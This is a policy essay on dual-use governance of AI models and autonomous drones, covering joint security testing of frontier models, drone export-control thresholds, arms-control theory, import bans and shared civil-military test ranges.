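Joint testing starts with the model, before anyone knows all its uses. President Trump justified it in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on the ground that advanced AI raises security concerns that need "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". The order of 2 June set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. It also created a voluntary scheme, which the White House finalised in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the scheme, developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

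The previous administration gave a similar reason. In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a testing taskforce with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called it a way to "unite our federal resources", MeriTalk reported.

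The simplest argument for working together is that no single agency knows enough to review general AI models, as Uren (2026) points out in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. Intelligence agencies understand hacking, but the NSA is not an obvious source of expertise on biological or chemical weapons. Uren wants intelligence agencies involved wherever they have special knowledge, but he does not want them to control the whole process, because AI affects the entire economy.

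The need for secrecy is another reason for joint testing. A tester has to know how a military network is defended to judge whether a model could break into it, and those details are classified. The models can also be dangerous. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, therefore arranged for tests in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

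Security officials pressed harder for a leading role after Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports their argument that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, must evaluate such systems before release. Later that year, according to VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and the NSA later published a warning and guidelines for companies. This gives the officials' argument some support, because an agency of codebreakers was well placed to understand the risk. But the companies, not government testers, had noticed the progress, so the case is better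 evidence for sharing information with security agencies than for joint testing.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, largely welcomed the June order. Rosen and O'Brien collected their responses in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. Rosen called the classified benchmarks and closer coordination with industry important steps. Theo Bearman wanted the tests to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as AI's ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien wanted the tests to include models that a company never plans to release, because companies use their most capable models internally first.

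### The agency that wants the capability

The NSA decides which models count as dangerous enough for the scheme, and it also wants to use them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A model that is better at finding such weaknesses is more dangerous in other hands and also more useful to the NSA.

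Supporters of early access do not always distinguish between using the models and judging them. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA "the most capable hacking tools", as quoted in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). That is a reason to give the NSA the models, but not to have it judge them. Himes thought the Commerce Department should have a role as well.

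One reply is that people who attack networks for a living are the best judges of a tool for attacking them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after NSA scrutiny, so the agency does not simply approve whatever it would like to use. But an agency that wanted a capability to itself might also prefer to delay its public release. The order provides only a weak check. The NSA's director must consult other officials before deciding that a model is covered, but most of them work on security, and the order does not list the Commerce Department among them. Commerce has a say only in the design of the tests and the voluntary scheme.

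Critics also object that outsiders cannot check the result. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported a complaint from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, that the NSA would label models using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Developers can decline to hand over their models, but they cannot opt out of the label. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for verifiable evidence about AI in place of "institutional faith".

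Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing the test questions would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, but the case for withholding the conclusions is weaker. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote a letter asking them to let it work with the NSA and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He noted that its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Bearman proposed letting qualified outside evaluators test the models too, which would add a check that did not depend on the government's interests.

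Commerce officials had also predicted that if intelligence agencies ran the tests, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would see safety testing as a weapon. So far the largest American developers have kept talking to the government. Anthropic was among the companies that reported their encryption work to it, even though Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. This is weak evidence that smaller firms would cooperate, and even weaker evidence that a foreign regulator would trust an American test it could not inspect.

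Some researchers would avoid these problems by separating civil and military work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls on institutions to separate civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and funding, and warns that rapid militarisation encourages premature deployment, especially in classified settings. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and began working with the defence ministry's laboratory, the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership as a turn towards military uses of AI in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). A civil tester without military ties would be easier to trust, but it would know less about the threats.

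Joint testers also need time and staff. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with each model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, praised the cut to 30 days because companies could then take part without delaying releases. Bearman pointed out that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time they get. The Brennan Center said that job cuts had destroyed decades of cybersecurity expertise in government, and that the order did not explain how agencies would staff the tests.

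Even with enough time, a test of hacking ability would not show that a model was reliable enough for a hospital or an air-defence unit. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise all general tests on these grounds and consider them no substitute for testing a system in its intended use. Joint testing could warn a government about how a model might be misused, but each user would still need evidence that the model was reliable enough for its own purpose.

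### Questions that divide the four views

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can tell military and civilian uses apart. A legal exemption works only if a regulator can see where it begins, and the Pegasus and peacekeeping examples suggest that this is often hard. Building separate military models would physically separate the two uses. A common baseline depends much less on the distinction, because an inspector who was unsure how to classify a system could still apply the minimum requirements. Joint testers assume that nobody can separate the uses before release, so they examine the model for military and civilian users together.

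Whether evidence from one use holds for another may depend on the kind of evidence. If a delivery company's navigation system fails in fog, an army would be foolish to ignore the result, and the baseline relies on findings of this kind. People who favour separate oversight can point out that civilian tests leave out jamming, deception and other conditions. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a model probably matters to every user, but an accuracy score from medical questions is of little use to a targeting officer.

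A system can also pass to a new user after it has been tested. Under a purely legal separation, a fire brigade that takes over an army's rescue software, for example, may have to repeat the safety work. It would have less to redo if the army had already met a civilian baseline. A joint test before release would help less, because the army might have retrained the model after the test. Separate models would make such transfers rarer but would not prevent them.

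A civil tester's independence matters most in joint testing. A tester that never works with security agencies can publish freely but may miss the gravest threats, and if it works closely with them it may lose the freedom to publish or disagree. A common baseline needs independence too, because an army that inspects itself against a civilian standard could interpret it leniently. Britain's promise of results "at least as good as" the law requires is more credible if somebody outside the ministry can check it.

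A developer might try to prohibit some military uses by contract. If such terms held, a company could sell the same model to hospitals and armies while still refusing to let it choose targets, which would weaken the case for building separate models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly a government may resist such terms. A developer may also be unable to see what a customer does on a classified network, in which case it would have to trust the customer to comply.

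## Can export controls tell a civilian autonomous system from a military one?

Governments have had the most practice at separating civilian from military technology in export licensing. An export control is a legal requirement to hold a government licence before sending an item, or knowledge of it, to a foreign country or person. Licensing officers usually work from a data sheet and the buyer's name, before the customer has flown or driven the machine.

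### How a dual-use control works

An exporter starts by checking a control list, such as the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), which combines controls from several international groups. These include the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The members of each group agree on a list, and each member applies it through its own law. The groups themselves do not issue licences. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Wassenaar, which works by consensus, so either can block a change that the other wants.

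Each entry on the list describes an item by measurable properties, such as how long an aircraft can stay in the air. If the item matches, the exporter looks up the destination. American rules give each entry one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. The same drone may need a licence for Brazil but not for Canada. A licence exception lets exporters send some shipments to close partners without a licence if they meet conditions such as notification and reporting. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter applies for one, and officials approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

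Control lists are never complete, so governments add catch-all controls, which depend on the expected use or user and can apply to unlisted items. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs permission to ship an unlisted item once the authorities have warned that it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must report it. The United States has similar rules. Its Commerce Department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which says that a named item now needs an export licence. This is much faster than getting dozens of governments to agree to change a list.

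An engineer can check a list entry against a data sheet. A catch-all control is harder to apply because the exporter has to know something about the customer, and a customer who plans to arm a drone has good reason to hide that plan.

### The thresholds for uncrewed aircraft

European and American law list the Wassenaar entry for non-military drones as 9A012. It covers uncrewed aircraft designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural vision, meaning sight unaided except by glasses. The aircraft must also be able to fly for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if it is designed to take off and stay stable in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour (25 knots) or more. Both flying times assume sea level and no wind. The American version had the same thresholds in January 2026, when the Federal Register (2026) reprinted it.

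The MTCR has a much higher threshold for its most sensitive items, called Category I, which include any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exporting them. Drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload are in Category II, where members have more freedom to approve a sale. Category II also covers some crop-spraying drones with tanks of more than 20 litres, because they could spread a chemical or biological agent. The MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) requires governments to consider how far a drone could trade payload for range. For example, a drone advertised as carrying 400 kilograms for 600 kilometres might be able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

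The United States has twice loosened its reading of these rules. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. These included the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. This cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025). Neither decision changed the text that the regime's 35 members share.

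Supporters of the changes argue that the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre rule was meant to stop the spread of nuclear delivery systems and that many drones now meet it without posing that threat. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* calls the regime "gravely out of date" for such aircraft. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes the 2025 change as welcome but "wholly insufficient". Speed is a reasonable guide to the missile threat, since air defences can shoot down a slow drone more easily than a ballistic missile, but it does not show whether a drone is civilian. A Reaper is a military aircraft at any speed. The debate over the MTCR has mostly been about which military drones to sell to whom.

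### Classifying a 45-minute quadcopter

Suppose a company sells a quadcopter that has an ordinary camera and can fly for 45 minutes. The operator steers it by video link, often when it is out of sight. At 60 kilometres per hour it could cover about 45 kilometres, far below the MTCR's range threshold.

A flight time of 45 minutes falls in the middle band of the Wassenaar entry, so whether the quadcopter is listed depends on the gusts it was designed to handle. The threshold is 46.3 kilometres per hour, or about 12.9 metres per second. A quadcopter designed for gusts of 13 metres per second is on the list and one designed for 12 is not, though a soldier could use either to look over a hill.

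American law has treated this quadcopter three ways in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, eased its rules in January and again in August.

| Period in 2026 | Built for gusts of 13 m/s | Built for gusts of 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January | Licence needed except for Australia, Canada and the UK | Outside 9A012, with minimal controls |
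| 20 January to 12 August | No licence needed for most Wassenaar members | Outside 9A012, with minimal controls |
| From 13 August | No licence needed for most countries | No licence needed for most countries, but now in 9A012 and covered by military end-use rules |

In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped the gust test and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Both versions of the quadcopter can now go to ordinary customers everywhere except Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine. But the rule also tightened some controls, as the law firm WSGR points out. The entry now covers the less sturdy model, which it didn't before. A seller dealing with China or any of five other listed countries has to check for military users and uses. For drones like this one, the bureau's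 controls now depend largely on the customer rather than on the drone's specifications.

BIS explained in January that capabilities that once gave armies an advantage had become cheap and widely available to consumers. It expected that month's changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year. The EU list still implements the Wassenaar controls, so a European maker of the same quadcopter would have to check its gust figure.

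Now suppose the company releases new software that lets the quadcopter plan its own route, avoid trees, navigate by camera when it loses the satellite signal, and follow a moving vehicle. These functions would help a surveyor or a film crew, and a soldier even more. They do not affect how long the quadcopter can fly, how far its battery could take it or what gusts it can withstand, so its classification under 9A012 stays the same.

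Adding autonomy would not affect whether a drone meets the MTCR range threshold either. The regime measures range with full fuel on a one-way trip, and ignores "limitations imposed by telemetry, data links or other external constraints". One of the main military benefits of autonomy is that a drone can keep going after it loses its radio link, but this does not increase its range as the regime measures it.

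Software changes the classification in some cases. 9A012 does not cover a simple drone that its operator can control only by eye, but it would if the drone were redesigned for controlled flight beyond the operator's sight. New features written for an army may also move a drone into 9A610, a stricter entry for military aircraft. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, BIS wants exporters to consider that entry if they add even one minor feature for a military customer that the civilian version would lack. A target-recognition program written for an army would probably count as such a feature, but a vehicle-following program that the company also sells to film crews would not, even if the code were nearly the same.

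BIS also said it would probably treat certain drones capable of military reconnaissance, surveillance or combat support as military. Exporters can't be sure which drones this covers, because a quadcopter with a good camera can do reconnaissance.

If the company exports the software separately, the controls on the software depend on the aircraft it is for. BIS removed national security controls from software for drones in the under-three-hour class but kept them for software for longer-flying ones. A company could therefore need a licence to export a navigation method to most countries for use in a four-hour drone, but no licence to export the same method for a 45-minute one.

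### What the thresholds leave out

Endurance, gust tolerance, range and payload mostly describe the airframe and its power supply. The American rule also keeps drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers, accelerometers or gyroscopes under national security controls, even if they can fly for only a few minutes. BIS did not want an adversary to buy a cheap drone and remove an expensive sensor. None of these criteria measures how well the software navigates or picks out a target.

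Regulators have tried using autonomy as a criterion. The EU's 2009 list covered drones with an autopilot that could fly and navigate by itself. Once hobbyists could buy such autopilots, that criterion would have covered a huge number of harmless drones, which is probably why the later entry uses endurance. The MTCR's entry for spraying drones still mentions autonomous flight, but it also covers drones flown by remote control beyond the operator's sight, so adding autonomy to one of those doesn't change whether it is covered.

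A better autonomy threshold would need a test score, such as how far a drone can fly without satellite signals before it gets lost. An inspector can time how long a battery lasts, but a navigation score would depend on the terrain, light and jamming, and a software update could change it. A government could still set such a threshold for a few clearly military functions, but it would have to run trials before it could classify any system.

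Physical thresholds can also be too broad. In August 2025 the State Department added large uncrewed underwater vehicles to the US Munitions List, which covers military items, even though civilian industry uses them for ocean research, oil and gas, and seabed construction. It had to exempt some activities at the same time (K&L Gates, *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption*, 2025).

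### Why some technologies are easier to control

Vaynman and Volpe offer an explanation for why drones are so hard to control. Their two measures, distinguishability and integration, each correspond to a different problem for states that want to limit a weapon. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes other weapons and trade secrets. States can usually cope with one problem but not with both, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

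The best evidence comes from long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Improvements in American spy satellites could also explain the change, but against this Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that stressed the growing physical differences between missiles and space rockets.

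Civil nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is confined to a small number of sites, and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so many states have accepted inspectors. Battleships were part of a huge shipping industry but had obvious guns and armour, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspections. Anti-satellite weapons were both hard to distinguish from civilian technology and hard to inspect without exposing other military secrets. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites supported much of American military power. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much. Talks failed three times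 between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe rate military drones as easy to distinguish from civilian ones until 2006, while drones were mainly military, and hard to distinguish afterwards, as cheap commercial models spread. States considered limits on drones in the later period but agreed on none.

The study covers 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. The same researchers rated the technologies and judged the outcomes, so the score is weaker evidence than it looks. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary records no attempt to limit them, and the lack of a treaty that nobody tried to negotiate is weak evidence of what makes treaties fail. The rocket case is more convincing because the countries and the weapon stayed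 the same while distinguishability changed.

Unlike a treaty, export controls don't require a rival's consent, and a government can demand design documents from its own companies without letting foreign inspectors in. The disclosure problem is therefore smaller, at least until officials want to check how a foreign customer uses the product. Officials still have to tell civilian versions from military ones. Wide civilian use is also a bigger problem for export controls than for treaties, because a buyer who can't get a licence can go to another country's supplier. BIS relied on this reasoning when it loosened its drone rules.

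### Drones, self-driving software and AI models compared

Vaynman and Volpe left components and supporting technologies out of their data, so they did not rate self-driving software. They discussed AI only as a forecast. The table extends their two scales to self-driving software and AI.

| | Small commercial drones | Self-driving software | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Low | Low to moderate | Very low |
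| Time to convert to military use | Minutes to days | Days for road convoys, months for combat | Seconds for a new request, longer for a targeting system |
| Integration in the civilian economy | High | Moderate and rising | Very high |
| Integration in armed forces | High | Low to moderate | Rising quickly |

The rating for drones applies only to small ones, because a large military drone such as the Reaper is easy to tell from a delivery drone. A single set of rules for all drones works badly for this reason.

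Self-driving software is harder to rate. Nobody can see its purpose from outside the vehicle, and an army could use it for supply convoys on ordinary roads with few changes, which argues for a low rating. But software for a city taxi relies on road markings, traffic rules and often detailed maps, while a combat vehicle has to cross open country as an enemy tries to confuse its sensors. To adapt the software for combat, developers would need new training data and long trials, which outsiders might notice, so it should be rated somewhat higher than a quadcopter. It is also less integrated than the motor vehicle itself, because it does one job and most cars don't have it. Governments that want to restrict it will find this easier now than after most new cars depend on it.

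General-purpose AI models rate near the bottom on distinguishability and near the top on integration. Vaynman and Volpe expected that any signs of military use would lie deep in code that states would refuse to reveal. *The GPT Dilemma* rated them similarly. However, a developer running a model on its own servers can read customers' requests, and may be able to tell a targeting officer from a student much better than a customs officer can tell two quadcopters apart. The developer loses this advantage when customers download the model or use it on a classified network, so a hosted model deserves a higher rating on distinguishability than a downloadable one.

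Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to limit behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies in the dead zone, but states can then respond only after someone has done the damage. Catch-all controls are a partial compromise, since they depend on use but apply before the shipment leaves. American officials had to test the idea on AI models in June 2026, when they placed export controls on two of them.

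### What leaked into the war in Ukraine

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Its quadcopters kept reaching both armies because volunteers and traders could buy them in other countries and send them on, which a manufacturer cannot easily prevent.

Components also reached military drones despite export controls. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, took apart Iranian-made drones recovered in Ukraine in 2022 and found that companies based in the United States had made 82% of the components. Many were ordinary commercial electronics. A brand name does not show who sold a part to Iran, and the manufacturer may have sold it legally to a distributor several steps earlier. Western governments later drew up a shared list of about 50 customs categories of goods that Russia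 needed for its weapons, including common chips, because they had accepted that performance thresholds would not catch these parts.

On 1 September 2023, China introduced its own drone controls on certain engines, lasers, communications equipment and anti-drone systems, with temporary controls on some consumer drones. It also banned the export of any civilian drone for military purposes. A year later it ended the temporary controls on consumer drones and added parts such as infrared cameras, targeting lasers and precise motion sensors. It kept a ban on exporting unlisted civilian drones when the seller knows they are for military use. China and the United States have both eased limits on ordinary drones and focused more on sensitive parts and suspicious customers.

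China's ban depends on what the seller knows. A trader who sells a thousand quadcopters to a farming company may suspect that the company doesn't farm, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the trader knew. Export controls can also hurt the side a government wants to help. Concern that Russia might capture advanced technology held back donations of large American drones to Kyiv, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

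Defenders of export controls reply that controls can be useful even when some goods get through, because smugglers charge extra, shipments arrive late, and factories may have to redesign weapons around the parts they can get. Economists at the Bank of Finland found some evidence of higher prices. Average prices of export-controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Part of the gap could be due to Russian buyers switching to better products within the same customs category, and higher prices do not show that Russian factories ran short of these goods.

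This defence works better for scarce parts than for quadcopters, because an army will pay double for a cheap drone that can find a tank. It works worst for software. A smuggler has to move every drone or chip separately, whereas one stolen copy of a navigation program can serve a whole fleet. The exception is software that stays on the supplier's computers, since the supplier can cut off a customer at any time.

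### Controls on imports

Governments also restrict imports. The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bans the import and sale of passenger cars containing certain automated driving software, or certain systems that connect a car to outside networks, from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and the ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Officials worried that a foreign government could take control of the cars remotely or use them to collect data on Americans.

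The rule depends on who designed or supplied the self-driving software and which government could pressure that company, not on whether the software is civilian or military. A carmaker can often determine this from contracts and ownership records. That is easier than predicting how someone will use the software, but still not simple, because a modern car contains code from many suppliers.

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and critical drone components to its list of products that pose a security risk. Mondaq's *Recent Updates to US Export Control Regulations Further Ease UAV Restrictions* says this bars importing them for use or sale, apart from exempt products. The ban stopped new models from getting the required authorisation, but people could keep flying drones they already owned. It was broader than the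 car rule because it covered drones from any foreign country, not just from rivals.

Security was not the only motive. On 13 August 2026, the day BIS eased drone exports, President Trump put tariffs on imported drones and parts. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) presents the two measures together as help for the domestic industry. A tariff makes little sense as protection against spying, since raising the price of a compromised drone doesn't make it less dangerous.

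Restrictions based on origin are easier to enforce than restrictions based on use, but they don't measure how well a product works. An American-made drone with badly written navigation software can comply with every import rule and still fly into a crowd.

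## What civil and military users share at a test range

Flight tests of a drone's safety often take place at a test range, which is land, sea or airspace that its owner has set aside and equipped for trials. Civil and military users test in many of the same places, but that alone is little evidence of how closely they work together, because two organisations can use the same runway for years without seeing each other's results.

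### Five things a site can share

Land and airspace are the easiest to share because users can take turns. A drone that might crash, or that flies beyond its operator's sight, needs space with few people below and no unexpected aircraft nearby. A site can also lend instruments such as tracking radars, cameras and jammers, which are expensive and rarely needed every day by a start-up.

Safety procedures specify who may fly, how close to people, and what happens if the radio link fails. Test methods are agreed ways of measuring performance, such as scoring how well a drone holds its route while someone jams its satellite signal. Data are records of what happened, including failures.

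A company reveals little by renting a runway, but its failure records could help a competitor or, if the drone is military, an enemy. Users therefore have the most reason to withhold the data that a safety regulator most needs.

### Civil sites in the United States

Congress created the main American network of drone test sites for civilian purposes. In 2012 it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up six sites, which began work in 2014. A seventh followed in 2016. In January 2026 the FAA announced two more, in Indiana and in the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, bringing the total to nine (FAA, *UAS Test Site Program*, 2026).

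The sites exist mainly to check that drones are safe before they fly routinely among other aircraft. The first seven all belong to public bodies such as universities and state agencies, and the FAA authorises these bodies to make flights that its ordinary rules forbid (*Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2020). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and wrote that report, counted about 15,000 test flights at the sites between 2015 and 2018.

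Defence work can use the same land, airspace and equipment as civil work. The FAA expects the test site programme to coordinate research with the Defense Department, and lists counter-drone technology among the sites' research areas. Nevada's site supports research in defence as well as public safety and farming, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Unmanned Aircraft Systems Test Site and Eagle Field Airport form strategic partnership*. It is unclear how much of the flying is for military customers.

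The sites also help clients write risk plans and safety cases and apply for permission to fly, so a company with a military product can learn civil safety procedures there. North Dakota's site was the first body outside the federal government to receive the FAA's unfiltered surveillance feed, according to AVweb's *FAA Radar Data Program Launches at UAS Test Site*.

The sites have had more trouble sharing data. GAO found in 2020 that the FAA had collected flight records for years without a plan for analysing them. Officials were wary of publishing more, partly because some of the information belonged to companies. Of the 18 site users GAO interviewed, 13 said public information about the research was limited. The FAA wrote an analysis plan that September and expanded its website, which satisfied the auditors.

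The FAA maintained that it could not share data from private users, according to Federal Times' *The FAA's use of drone program data doesn't fly with the GAO* (2020). If a company found a fault at a civil site, an army thinking of buying the same drone would not necessarily hear about it.

### Army ranges open to private firms

The US Army used to rank requests for time on its ranges from one to five, with industry last at five, according to Developments Today's *The Army is trying to make its most valuable proving grounds easier to use*. A defence company could wait up to 18 months for a booking.

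On 7 August 2026 the Army opened five ranges to private firms for their own research. According to Military Times, the permitted tests vary by range. Companies can test long-range weapons at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, for example, but only drones and counter-drone systems at West Cibola Range in Arizona. The other three ranges are Camp Shelby in Mississippi, Camp Grayling in Michigan and a range in Morocco.

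A company requests range time through a website, and the Army assigns someone to guide it through the booking. The company does not need a contract or any earlier dealings with the government, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Army attempting to cut tech-testing wait times down to 30 days* (2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll promised access within 30 days to any company that can get to a range, although the Army does not guarantee a particular place or date. By November, officials said waits had already fallen sharply, according to Myers's *Need range time?* (2026).

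The Army also scheduled a jamming trial for companies at Camp Grayling in the week of 13 September, and expected to repeat it every quarter. The Army meant the trial to imitate conditions in Ukraine, where both sides jam drones' radio links and satellite navigation. Such conditions are expensive for companies to reproduce.

Opening a range to private firms is different from opening it to civilian uses. The Army wants drones, counter-drone systems, long-range weapons and cheap interceptors to reach soldiers sooner. Its announcement doesn't exclude firms that make delivery drones, but it includes no provision for passing results to the FAA. A civilian company would mainly gain test space and access to jamming.

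Yuma Proving Ground, the larger Army site that includes West Cibola, offers more in test methods. It became several government agencies' main range for testing defences against small drones after the Pentagon set up a joint counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, in August 2025. Staff there have developed their own instruments and ways of analysing performance, according to CUAS Hub's *Yuma Proving Ground designated primary interagency C-sUAS test range*. If agencies test competing products at one range in the same way, they can compare the results, which is much harder when each agency designs its own trial.

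The Air Force has not yet joined the Army's scheme. In October Brigadier General Mark Massaro, the commander of its test center, said it was studying how the Army had opened its ranges (Seck, 2026, *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*). He had earlier arranged access for particular tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Seven start-ups visited Edwards Air Force Base in California in January, but only for an open house where they met engineers (Duchscherer and Kohler, 2026, *Experimental Test Force partners with Griffiss Institute to bridge sUAS industry engagement*).

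A private company, Second Bend Labs, runs a 400,000-acre range near Moody Air Force Base in Georgia. It wants to give start-ups easier access than a military base would and have them share equipment, while still letting troops test drones there. Its users have included an Air Force special tactics squadron and the drone maker Red Cat, according to Defense One's *New test range opens for the startup-war era*. The company has an operating agreement with Moody. The land is private but lies under a military operations area, where air traffic controllers keep airliners away from military training.

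### European sites

The company WholeShip runs the National Drone Hub in Cornwall, south-west England, with the Royal Navy. The hub has four runways and more than 8,000 square kilometres of segregated offshore airspace, which controllers keep clear of other traffic. In December 2025 the hub began a project with Cornwall Airport Newquay, a civil airport, to add a second area off the north coast (McNabb, 2025, *Spaceport Cornwall and National Drone Hub Launch UK Autonomy Testing Project*).

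The new airspace still needed approval when the project started. The partners were preparing a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a civil method for assessing who could be hurt on the ground or in the air and how the operator will reduce the danger. Military and civilian users would therefore share a safety procedure as well as the airspace. The partners announced no plan to exchange flight data.

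Britain's defence ministry opened a drone centre in Swindon in June 2026 and calls it the largest in Europe (Singsit, 2026, *UK MoD opens Europe's largest drone testing centre in Swindon*). It would count as a shared site, like Cornwall, only if civilian customers also used it. In March 2025, Denmark's defence minister chose HCA Airport, a civil airport near Odense, for a Defence Drone Centre (Unmanned Airspace, *Civil/military integration*). The armed forces and civil aviation will at least share an airport there.

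The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence, has worked on sharing airspace away from test ranges. On 3 February 2025 a German Heron TP, a large military drone, flew between Germany and the Netherlands through airspace under both military and civilian control. Controllers on both sides had to agree on procedures, but they did not need to know how well the drone's sensors worked.

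DIANA, a NATO innovation programme, connects start-ups to existing test centres in member countries instead of building one large range. It looks for products with both civil and military uses, so a start-up may use the same laboratory's instruments and methods to prepare for both markets. Whether the civil regulator sees the results depends on the start-up and the laboratory.

The table compares the sites whose arrangements are clearest.

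| | Land and airspace | Instruments | Safety procedures | Test methods | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's civil sites | Shared | Shared | Civil rules | Some coordinated research | Flight records go to the FAA |
| Army's five ranges | Open to private firms | Jamming at Camp Grayling | Army rules | None announced | None announced |
| Second Bend Labs | Private land, military airspace | Start-ups can share equipment | Agreement with the air base | Troops and firms test together | None announced |
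| Cornwall | Civil airport, military-supported airspace | None announced | Civil risk assessment | None announced | None announced |

### Jamming, foreigners, secrets and accidents

A jammer that blocks satellite navigation for a test drone can also affect an aircraft passing outside the range. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Defense Department, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission each have their own policies on such interference, and that testers need approval before they interfere with satellite navigation or communications. Second Bend Labs has military airspace overhead, but when it opened it was still seeking rule changes or waivers for realistic jamming.

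Developers who cannot get permission may discover a weakness very late. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial firms, invited five companies to a four-day jamming trial in Alaska. Most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. At first the systems struggled to stay on course and track targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected.

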